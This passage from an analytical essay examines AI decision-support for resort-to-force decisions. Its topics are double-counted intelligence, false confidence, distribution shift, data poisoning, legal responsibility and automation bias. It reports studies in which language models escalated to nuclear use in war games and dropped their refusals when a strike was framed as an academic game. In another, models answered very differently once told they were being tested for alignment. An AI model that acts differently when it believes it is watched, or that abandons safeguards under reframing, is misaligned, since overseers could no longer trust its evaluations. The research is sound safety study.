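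In the border case, a commercial satellite firm could publish a picture of the trains, a news site could write about the picture, and a foreign ministry could mention the news story in a cable. The outlier models would then find the story and the cable, even though the detection models had already registered the trains. If the leader in the system that Assaad and Williams imagined took the strike plan as confirmation of the threat analysis behind it, the leader would be counting the trains again.

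Probasco and colleagues describe a related problem, in which one platform floods the data stream with readings from a single sensor and both people and computers give them too much weight. They don't measure the size of this effect, but the arithmetic shows that it could be very large. The obvious protection is to trace every item back to its original observation before combining any of them. Language models can make this harder by paraphrasing reports, since analysts often recognise a copy by its wording. Separate sensors can also share a fault, even when no report has been copied.

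### Caveats lost on the way up

An intelligence judgement usually contains two kinds of uncertainty. US guidance reproduced in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) separates how likely an event is from how much confidence analysts have in their sources and reasoning. Analysts might judge an attack "likely" based on one untested agent's report or on twenty intercepts.

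Suppose an analyst writes: "Based on a single source of unknown reliability, we assess with low confidence that an attack in the next two weeks is likely." A division chief shortens this to "an attack in the next two weeks is likely". The probability is the same, but the cabinet no longer knows that one more satellite pass could overturn the assessment. The missing information about confidence may be the most useful part of the original sentence for a leader deciding whether to act now or wait.

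Language models can also make findings look more certain when they summarise documents. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared summaries with the original scientific texts and found that models often turned narrow findings into general claims. In one example, an abstract reported that its findings had implications for government communicators, and the summary turned this into advice to consider more formal designs. When the prompt asked for accuracy, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with a simple request (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The interval is wide, the example comes from Claude 2, which is now old, and scientific abstracts differ from intelligence reports. Still, the results are a good reason to check summaries against their originals instead of relying on an instruction to be careful.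 An agency could also keep the source and confidence statements in fixed fields that every summary must include.

### The false confidence theorem

The errors described so far come from how people build or use a probability, but *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) identifies a case in which correct calculations produce misplaced certainty.

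Satellite operators use noisy tracking data to estimate how far apart two objects will be at their closest approach. They then calculate the probability that the true distance is smaller than the objects' combined radius, which would mean a collision. When the data are poor, the estimate is more uncertain and the probability spreads over a wider area. The collision zone stays the same size, so past a certain point, worse tracking leaves less of the probability inside it and makes a collision look less likely.

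The effect is easiest to see when the best estimate is a direct hit. The calculated probability of safety is then

*e*^(−*R*²/2*S*²),

and any other estimate gives a higher one. If *S* is ten times *R*, this is *e*^(−0.005), or 99.5%. The operator will be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe whatever the data show, even if they are about to collide. Balch and colleagues write that ratios above ten are normal. A low alarm threshold helps only up to a point. A NASA team treated any collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. With a combined radius of five metres and an uncertainty above about 170 metres, no possible reading would reach even that threshold.

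The theorem generalises this to methods that infer a continuous quantity, such as a position, from noisy data and express the result as an ordinary probability distribution. For any such method, there is some false statement that receives at least 99% belief in at least 95% of repetitions, and the same holds for any other two percentages below 100%. The proof uses a zone around the true value that is small enough to receive less than 1% of the probability in at least 95% of repetitions. The statement "the true value lies outside this zone" is false, yet it receives more than 99% in those repetitions. This happens because probabilities must add up to one, so any belief withheld from "collision" goes to "no collision", even when the reason for withholding it is ignorance.

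In *Confidence in confidence distributions!* (2020), Cunen, Hjort and Schweder reproduced the effect in a simpler example and offered a different statistical method that avoids it there. When they simulated objects barely on a collision course, this method wrongly gave more than 95% confidence in safety in only 5% of cases. They also point out that experienced satellite analysts know about the problem. These analysts use a high collision probability to pick out dangerous encounters and don't read a low one as a guarantee of safety.

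Much of this does not carry over to a decision on war. "Will the neighbour attack?" is a yes-or-no question about intentions, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also shows only that some false statement will be given a high degree of belief, and that statement may be unimportant. Balch and colleagues say that analysts must check case by case whether an important statement is affected.

Suppose that, early in a missile's flight, radar can predict its point of impact only to within 100 kilometres, and the capital has a radius of 10 kilometres. A calculation that treats all impact points as equally plausible beforehand will give at least a 99.5% chance that the missile will miss the capital, wherever it is heading. A better calculation would account for the fact that states aim missiles at cities more often than at empty fields, but a leader who saw only "99.5% safe" would not know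 which calculation had been used. This false confidence makes a missed attack more likely, whereas ignoring the base rate makes a false alarm more likely. In both cases, it helps to ask whether the system would have displayed much the same number if the opposite were true, because if so, the number is not evidence.

### How well do officials judge?

Human officials are a fairer comparison for these systems than an ideal judge. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who were attending four advanced military education programmes. In most groups, over 90% of those invited took part. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The officials made 63,130 judgements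 in total.

When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. When they chose "almost certain" from a list of verbal terms, they were wrong 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so the typical official would have done better by answering 50% to everything. The statements they rated more likely were true more often, so they had real knowledge, but overconfidence cancelled out its value. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better by being less certain about every answer. They were about as overconfident as members of the public recruited online for one of the same surveys.

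The officials also leaned towards believing whatever statement they were shown. Friedman randomly asked some of them questions such as whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and asked others whether ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average probabilities from the two groups should add up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs of questions they came to 110%.

Friedman's results come from quick survey answers, and written intelligence assessments may be better. He cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, which found that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident. Brier scores also depend on how difficult the questions are, so they don't show that machines forecast better than officials. The one human volunteer in the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, who had internet access, scored 0.105, almost level with the best models. But Friedman's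 results do rule out the assumption that an official's confidence is a reliable check on a machine's.

Officials made better estimates after two minutes of training. Those who first read that earlier participants had been overconfident scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for those who hadn't (lower is better), mostly because they became more cautious. Friedman did not test whether the effect lasts. He also recommends weighing several explanations at once, and gives the example of the aluminium tubes that Iraq was importing in 2002. US analysts concentrated on whether the tubes were for nuclear centrifuges, when they were for conventional rockets. In the border case, an alert that covers only the possibility of an attack can lead analysts to make the same mistake. They could instead assign probabilities to an invasion, an exercise, a bluff and a harvest, adding up to 100%.

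## Why do algorithmic recommendations fail in a crisis?

A calibration score describes past cases, so a well-calibrated model will stay that way only while new cases resemble the old ones. A neighbouring state may behave differently when it is preparing for war than it does in peacetime. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use, and it is one cause of brittleness.

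### Peacetime data in a crisis

A model uses its training examples to estimate *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability that the neighbour is doing *y* when the sensors record *x*. A crisis can produce an *x* that was never in the training data, such as the rush of grain trains after the bridge collapsed. Software can at least compare today's traffic with the training data and flag readings outside the usual range.

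A crisis can also change what *x* means while *x* still looks normal. In the system that Assaad and Williams imagined, the strategy models learned from civilian data how the neighbour's commanders move. Suppose that on 95% of the evenings when the army chief's phone was at his flat, he was there too. Before an invasion he moves to a bunker and leaves the phone behind. The model still gives a 95% probability that he is at home. A check for unusual inputs would not catch the mistake, because the input is normal, and a strike on the flat would begin a war without hitting him.

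Assaad and Williams point out that the system's estimate of whether a plan will succeed depends partly on the same model. So the leader could be too confident of winning as well as wrong about the target.

Probasco and colleagues recall that civilian models of shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. They also warn that a model trained to find flooded buildings in Houston might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different from above. A retailer finds out quickly that its forecast was wrong because the wrong goods pile up in the warehouse, but a defence ministry may not find out until it has acted on the forecast.

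### Can software forecast the start of a war?

Forecasts of violence can look more accurate than they are because fighting usually continues where it is already happening. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 monthly records from many countries, with fighting in 100 of them. In 95 of those, the fighting continued from the previous month, and in the other five it had just broken out. In another five records, fighting had just stopped. A program that always predicts no change from the previous month would be right 990 times out of 1,000 but miss all five outbreaks.

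In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), the hard problem is predicting outbreaks of violence in previously peaceful countries. A country's recent violence predicts further violence well, but these countries have had none. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh trained a model on topics drawn from more than four million newspaper articles and found useful signals of such outbreaks. The signals were good enough to help decide where to send mediators or aid, which do little harm if the forecast is wrong, but a decision to use force needs much better evidence.

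Most of this research also concerns civil wars. States have fought only a few dozen wars with each other since 1945, too few to train a model well or test it with confidence. Probasco and colleagues point out that even weather forecasts, which draw on known physical laws, are reliable only about a week ahead. They cite a review which found that few models of military operations, apart from those based on physics, had been properly validated.

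Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect data. The neighbour's president may not have decided whether to invade, in which case no intercept or image can reveal her decision. Her choice may also depend on what the state running the software does next.

### Three kinds of complexity

Assaad and Williams describe three kinds of complexity that AI adds to the whole decision process. One is *interactive and nonlinear complexity*, which arises when parts depend on each other, so that a fault in one causes faults in others, often far from where it began. The number of possible connections grows faster than the number of parts. Ten parts can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. In the border case, a faulty counter on one railway line might record every train twice, which raises the threat analysis from "watch" to "warning" and moves a strike to the top of the strategy models' list. A planner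 who reviews the strike will find nothing wrong with it, because the fault is several steps back, in a counter she doesn't know about.

*Software complexity* comes from models whose outputs are probabilistic and whose reasoning people can't easily follow. When such a model produces something strange, an analyst may not be able to tell an error from a rare but genuine warning. Assaad and Williams add that a machine's purpose and capabilities limit this unpredictability. For example, a program that can only write assessments can't launch a missile, though it may write a bad assessment. Designers can tighten these limits by giving each model fewer functions and connections.

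*Dynamic complexity* comes from the speed and scale at which AI systems work, change and spread. Developers reuse datasets for purposes nobody had in mind when workers, often in another country, labelled them. The data also become outdated as politics changes. Even current data may combine information from different moments, because inputs arrive with different delays.

Threat-analysis software can produce a false warning when accurate information reaches it with different delays. Suppose a neighbouring country's railway ministry orders wagons to be ready for tanks on Monday, then cancels the order on Tuesday. A listening post intercepts both messages, but by Wednesday morning only the first has been translated. A satellite photographs grain trains that day, and the image reaches the software within minutes. At noon the software combines the cancelled order with the new image and wrongly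 reports that the neighbour is loading its tanks.

A partial remedy is to show when each event happened as well as when the report came in. An analyst could then see that the most alarming item was two days old and ask what else was in the translation queue. This costs little compared with a new model, but it doesn't help when the delay is unknown, which Assaad and Williams consider quite possible in a network of scattered sensors and human translators.

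### Deception and poisoning

So far the neighbour has not tried to mislead anyone, but an adversary that knows it is being monitored by software has good reason to. It can use deception, such as dummy tanks or false radio traffic, to change what a trained model observes. It can also corrupt the examples from which a model learns, which is called data poisoning, so that the model already contains an error when it enters service. Ordinary tests may miss the error if it appears only in circumstances that the testers didn't try.

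Poisoning in this strict sense usually requires access to the data, but an adversary can achieve a similar effect through activity it lets others observe. Before attacking Israel in October 1973, Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal, and Israeli intelligence mistook the final build-up for another one. A model trained on several years of such exercises would learn that massed tanks near the border are normal. The records would be accurate and correctly labelled, so checking them for tampering would not reveal the problem.

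An adversary can make its preparations look harmless so that a warning process misses the attack, or fake preparations to provoke a false alarm and make the other side look like the aggressor. Probasco and colleagues note that some adversaries are better than others at deceiving and at hiding from intelligence collection, so the data may be worst on the adversaries for which good data matter most.

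### When does the law excuse the mistake?

Ashley Deeks, the legal scholar who described the unrecognised warning shot, has worked out what might follow legally from such errors. In a brief that appears in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a set of policy recommendations for the Australian government, Deeks names three sources of error. Her fuller scenarios involve armed underwater vehicles that State A has authorised to defend it automatically:

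- *A flawed system.* Two of State B's warships sail peacefully through State A's waters, as the law allows. The vehicles take this for an imminent attack and sink them.
- *A poisoned system.* State B has corrupted the data on which the vehicles were trained. They take State C's cruise ship, with 1,000 passengers aboard, for an attacking warship, and fire at it and at a naval centre on State C's coast.
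- *Two interacting systems.* State A's vehicles approach State B's vehicles and probe them with sonar. State B's vehicles jam the sonar, State A's fire warning shots, and State B's sink them. Each side tested its own vehicles, but neither expected to meet another unmanned system.

The UN Charter does not specify how careful a state must be to avoid using force in mistaken self-defence. On a strict reading, the state is responsible for every such mistake. Deeks tentatively concludes that states are more likely to accept a test of good faith and objective reasonableness, judged by what the state could have known at the time. There is some precedent. After a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for a factual error, and several other states seemed to agree.

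With an automated system, most of the evidence of reasonableness comes from before the crisis. Deeks would look for adequate training data, realistic tests and a legal review of the weapon. She also wants very high performance requirements, friendly hackers who try to break in, and trials against an opposing AI system. If states think reasonableness doesn't require all these measures, she would have them adopt a stricter "abundance of caution" standard that does.

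State A might therefore escape responsibility for the flawed system, but only if it could show that it had prepared carefully. In the poisoning case, if State B corrupted the data before State A's final tests, a reasonable state would probably have discovered it. If State B did so afterwards, State A might plead *force majeure*, an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control. That plea fails if the state helped to cause the event or accepted the risk of it, and some lawyers would say that anyone who deploys such vehicles accepts the risk of hacking. State B may also have broken the law, particularly if it could foresee that the vehicles would fire.

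In the third case, Deeks thinks both states would probably be at fault. She argues that an encounter between two unmanned systems might have counted as unforeseeable in 2015, but no longer does because so many states now use them.

Deeks suggests that the same approach would apply to a state that used force on the advice of a decision-support system. Her test therefore gives governments a legal reason to keep records of how they tested their software, but it does much less to prevent the war. State B has to respond within hours of losing its ships, long before any court has examined the training data. Deeks also expects adversaries to forgive a machine's error less readily than a human one.

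### Misread signals

The warning shots in the third scenario failed because a signal works only if the other side understands it. According to Assaad and Williams, AI-enabled systems in a 2020 wargame by the research organisation RAND were poor at understanding human signals of deterrence, which made escalation more likely. For example, a government might leave its bombers on the ground to show restraint, but a machine that counts only movements would miss the signal.

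A wargame of this kind is limited evidence about actual software, because people decide how the imagined machines would behave and the result partly reflects their expectations. People misread signals too. In October 1962, US ships dropped small depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, and the crew could not be sure that the charges were only a signal. Assaad and Williams point out that if Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on board, had interpreted them differently, the submarine could have launched a nuclear torpedo. Arkhipov could at least ask himself what the Americans were trying to achieve, whereas an automated system can take that into account only if its designers have built it in.

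### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have used simulated crises to test whether language models, which have learned from a great deal of writing about deterrence, handle signals better. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one of the first large studies, in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had each of five models control eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. Each nation chose among 27 actions, from negotiation to war. All the models escalated at first, without a predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that most of the models took violent or nuclear actions, but only rarely.

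The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts by having both play a crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed. The models also failed to reflect meaningful differences between opponents. Because these models are now old, the two studies are better evidence of what to test for than of how current models behave.

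Payne, a professor at King's College London, used newer models, though developers have since replaced them too. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and in each game two players led imaginary nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war, and the models saw only descriptions of them, without numbers. Some nuclear moves randomly turned out more severe than the model had chosen.

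The shares of its games in which each model reached three of Payne's thresholds were as follows:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading on its own. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because a random accident escalated a severe action. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once.

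Payne also reports 95% for two different results. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the figure for threats, while a later passage in his paper uses it for the tactical use of nuclear weapons. Both can be true, since 95% means 20 of the 21 games in each case, but threatening to use a nuclear weapon is very different from detonating one.

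An AI adviser that seems restrained may escalate when it faces a deadline. In Payne's war games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against another model. In those with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of the time. The median of its most severe actions rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, where 125 is a nuclear signal and 1,000 is full nuclear war. The scenarios with deadlines also differed from the others in other ways, which may explain part of the change. Even so, a ministry that tested an AI adviser only without deadlines could badly misjudge what it would recommend in a crisis.

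No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting line, which made up 6.9% of all actions. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

A good analysis also did not guarantee a cautious action. In one game, Claude described how each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and then de-escalated. In another, it identified a similar spiral but ordered a large nuclear escalation anyway, on the grounds that backing down would look weak. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, two scholars of international relations, hope that AI could help leaders see when an adversary is acting out of fear, and they use thought experiments about past crises to make the case in another brief in the collection edited by Erskine. Payne's games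 suggest that software might supply that insight, but that a government should not assume the software's recommendation will reflect it.

### The same facts in different words

If an adviser's recommendation changes while the facts stay the same, it partly depends on something other than the facts. Researchers can test for this without knowing the right answer, which makes the test especially useful for decisions about war.

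*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. Varying the country concerned and adding sentences turned these into 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts.

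That figure sounds worse than it is, because even a model that picked the same option 85% of the time would pick it in all five runs only about 44% of the time (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). Such a model would pick it in at least four of the five runs about 84% of the time, but Jensen and colleagues found that level of agreement on only 67% of prompts. The models must therefore have been consistent on some scenarios and close to guessing on others, and an official who asks only once can't tell which kind of scenario hers is.

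Some of the variation arose because the researchers shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that makes a model's choice of words fairly random. A ministry could choose a setting that gives nearly the same answer every time, which would make the answers look more reliable. But they would be no better justified, and a small change in the prompt's wording might still reverse them.

The effects of other prompt changes are harder to judge. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that states in different positions may have good reasons to act differently, and that their test can't show whether these differences are appropriate. For three models, the share of nuclear answers also rose when the prompt added that the state's survival was at risk and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. A threat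 to survival is a relevant fact, so part of that change may be reasonable.

Changing only the language is a cleaner test of how wording affects a model's recommendations. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models a contest between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons, and kept the earlier moves the same in each language. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese rather than English. Several models also refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same choice was a move in an academic game. Refusal is therefore a weak safeguard, because a staff officer may unintentionally remove it by calling the problem an exercise.

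Adding one sentence to a prompt can change how willing a language model is to order a war, even if the sentence contains no information about the war. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to order a full-scale war. Each prompt gave a high or low value for the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Every model judged all 32 combinations ten times with the added sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" and ten times without it, for 12,800 judgements in all. The sentence lowered the average score from 20.7 to 7.3. All 20 models became less willing, and the score for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

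The sentence also changed which facts most affected the models' scores. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 of them once it was added. The order changed mainly because the chance of success and public support had less effect. Chupilkin found no clear evidence that civilian deaths had more effect across the models as a group.

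The test has another weakness as a measure of good advice, which makes the lower scores less reassuring. The war's stated aim was to force another government to change its policy, and no attack had occurred or was expected, so the war would have been illegal under the UN Charter whatever its chance of success. A good legal adviser would have said so in all 32 cases. The prompt allowed only a number, and without the extra sentence the average was about 21 when it should have been zero.

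### Do these games resemble real advice?

An obvious objection is that no government would use a language model this way. In the games, the models play a leader who has no staff or allies to consult. Jensen and colleagues say their multiple-choice format isn't meant to show how anyone uses or should use these models. Chupilkin calls his task deliberately stylised.

In Payne's games, the side that takes the more severe action gains territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead wins outright. A model that never makes concessions may just have worked out how to win. Real concessions can bring benefits that his scoring leaves out, such as peace, trade and a less fearful neighbour. The high rates of nuclear use in the games therefore can't be used to estimate what the same models would recommend to a cabinet.

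Payne replies that direct control is not the main concern. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026), but models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise predicts that AI will mainly affect how people think about escalation and risk. Jensen and colleagues add that planners give leaders a short list of options to compare.

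This reply shows that the models' tendencies are worth studying, but not that the games measure them correctly. The comparisons within each study are more convincing than the totals. Chupilkin's extra sentence and the change to Japanese would also be irrelevant to a real decision, so advice that changed because of them would be faulty. The effect might be smaller, since a real adviser would work from long documents in which a stray sentence would matter less. Nobody can tell without testing the particular system on the kind of material it will receive.

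In the border case, one planner might ask the software how to defend against the coming attack, while another supplies the same images and intercepts but asks what the trains could mean. The first planner assumes that the trains signal an attack. A ministry could put both questions to the software several times and give the cabinet the full range of answers. If half recommend a strike and half recommend waiting for the next satellite pass, the cabinet should know that before it considers any one plan.

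## When do decision makers trust a machine too much?

Decision makers trust a machine too much when they rely on its output more than its accuracy warrants. A cabinet that sees the full range of a program's answers may still adopt the one that sounds most certain, but that isn't always a mistake, since an accurate program deserves more trust than a poor one. A high rate of agreement with a machine therefore doesn't by itself show automation bias.

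### Reliance, complacency and aversion

Suppose an analyst can tell military trains from civilian ones 70% of the time, the software can do so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, one of them must be right. Only the software is right in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of all cases, and only the analyst is right in 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%. The software is right in 27 of every 34 disagreements, or 79%, so an analyst with no other information should accept its answer.

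In a crisis the neighbour begins to disguise its trains, and the software's accuracy drops to 60% while the analyst's stays at 70%. Only the software is right in 18% of cases and only the analyst in 28%, so the software is right in just 39% of disagreements. If the analyst keeps deferring to the software as she did before, her once justified reliance has become automation bias.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls errors of commission and omission. People make an error of commission when they act on a wrong output, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. In a warning process, these roughly correspond to false alarms and missed attacks.

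Complacency is a lapse in monitoring that can begin long before any error. An analyst may stop opening the raw images because the software has been right for two years, and this does no harm until the software is wrong. Good performance can make complacency worse. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

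People can also reject a machine's output when they should accept it, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The US Navy's investigation found, more narrowly, that the system's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. In either account, more trust in the machine might have prevented the deaths.

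### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, less than two weeks later, a US Navy F/A-18. Three people died. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid.

The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly, and its crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising general types of threat, not on spotting false alarms. A US Defense Science Board task force later found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust its software.

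These findings make it hard to blame the shootdowns on gullible individuals. The crew that fired on the Tornado did roughly what the army had trained it to do. Horowitz and Kahn likewise point to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. If an organisation builds excessive trust in the machine into its rules, even a sceptical operator has little opportunity to act on her doubts.

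Accounts disagree on whether operators of Lavender, the Israeli targeting tool, trusted it too much. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, quotes a report that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the tool's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If so, training the operators would have changed little.

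A defence ministry could make the same mistake before a war. Suppose it adopts a rule that any warning above 80% goes to the cabinet with strike options. The ministry has then decided how much to trust the software, perhaps years before the crisis, and the officials who follow the rule need not be biased.

### What people do when a machine disagrees

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest relevant experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, whether they said it had been extensively tested, and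 whether its advice was correct.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice, but this figure understates how persuasive the advice was. The advice was random and there were only two possible answers, so it would have contradicted participants about half the time. If they rarely changed an answer that matched the advice, they switched in nearly half of the rounds where the advice contradicted them.

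When the advice came from an AI, the share of people who changed their answers depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured through quiz questions, familiarity and experience. The estimated share was 20% among people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Their explanation is that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. By comparison, describing the AI as extensively tested raised the share by less than two percentage points.

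It is unclear how much of this was automation bias. During practice, participants identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 50%, and a person who is nearly guessing loses little by taking advice. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. Blindly accepting the random advice would have given a share near 50%, so the people who knew more about AI seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad.

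In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants had to distinguish enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation and decide whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and when it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases. Because the disagreement was random, deferring to it makes anyone who was doing better than chance less accurate. A robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen, and making the robot more humanlike increased trust only modestly, so a plain dashboard might have a similar influence.

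Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the aircraft was enough to find the right answer. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores, sex and background in AI, the researchers estimated that cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%) for the survey group.

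Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, whereas the description made little difference to the comparison group. Paying attention to testing is sensible if the description is true, but here the quality of the advice was the same in both cases. A supplier's unsupported claims might therefore mislead the same cadets.

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials in both groups, but this figure is probably misleading. The cadets completed 516 of the relevant trials, and the advice must have been correct in about half of them. If all 229 reported cases were truly aversion, the cadets would have rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations. In most of these cases, the cadets had much more likely already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

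*Black Box Warfare*, a larger military study, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system and did find strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*). That is some reason to expect leaders deciding on war, where the stakes are higher still, to be wary of a machine's contribution. But ministers can be wary only if their brief still identifies what came from a machine.

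All four studies measured choices, which makes them better evidence than opinion surveys, but the choices were quick and had no real consequences. In the aircraft and robot experiments, the researchers also fixed the accuracy of the advice or left it to chance. An analyst who questions a current language model gets several paragraphs of argument and a reply to each objection. This exchange could expose a weak assessment or make it more persuasive, and these experiments can't show which.

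### What officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) comes closer to the decision to go to war, but it measures stated attitudes. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic-level decisions. In a conjoint experiment, he showed them imaginary systems with randomly varied features and estimated how much each feature affected their answers.

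Officers said they trusted AI more when it was precise, served non-lethal purposes and left people some control. International oversight also increased their trust. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier commentary, reported that service members doubted the merits of teaming up with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-peer adversary.

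People who express doubts about AI in a survey may still rely on it at work. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), which drew on 35 systematic reviews of AI in government, found that some officials used algorithms they had misgivings about, while others trusted an algorithm but didn't use it. Some followed an algorithm only when it confirmed what they already suspected. In the border case, a minister who has long expected an invasion might distrust AI in general and still welcome this warning.

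Lushenko also notes that people may come to trust AI by watching others use it, and that leaders' behaviour shapes what subordinates adopt. If a defence minister opens every meeting with the software's assessment, a junior official who questions that assessment also has to challenge the minister.

People may also distrust one kind of output and accept another. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, compared advice from a robot with advice from a person. Participants often questioned the robot's moral authority, and one called it "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". This selective distrust offers little protection if the intelligence is wrong. A leader could reject the software's strike plan on principle, but accept its false report that an attack is imminent and order her own strike in response.

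### Renic's argument about tragic sensibility

The experiments test whether people accept a wrong answer. Neil Renic, who teaches military ethics at the University of New South Wales, is more worried that software will change which questions leaders ask. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Just war thinking, the long tradition of moral argument about war, asks whether a war has a reasonable prospect of success and whether limited force is likely to escalate. Both questions seem to call for a probability, which makes software attractive.
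2. Success means something different in each war. For Ukraine it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the territory that Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. Patterns from past wars may therefore be irrelevant to the next one.
3. Software can process data on equipment, money and geography, but nobody can properly quantify will, morale and luck, which also help to decide wars.
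4. An apparently scientific estimate makes leaders too confident despite these gaps. It also encourages them to treat war as a technical problem and to stop asking what a just peace would be and what it should cost.
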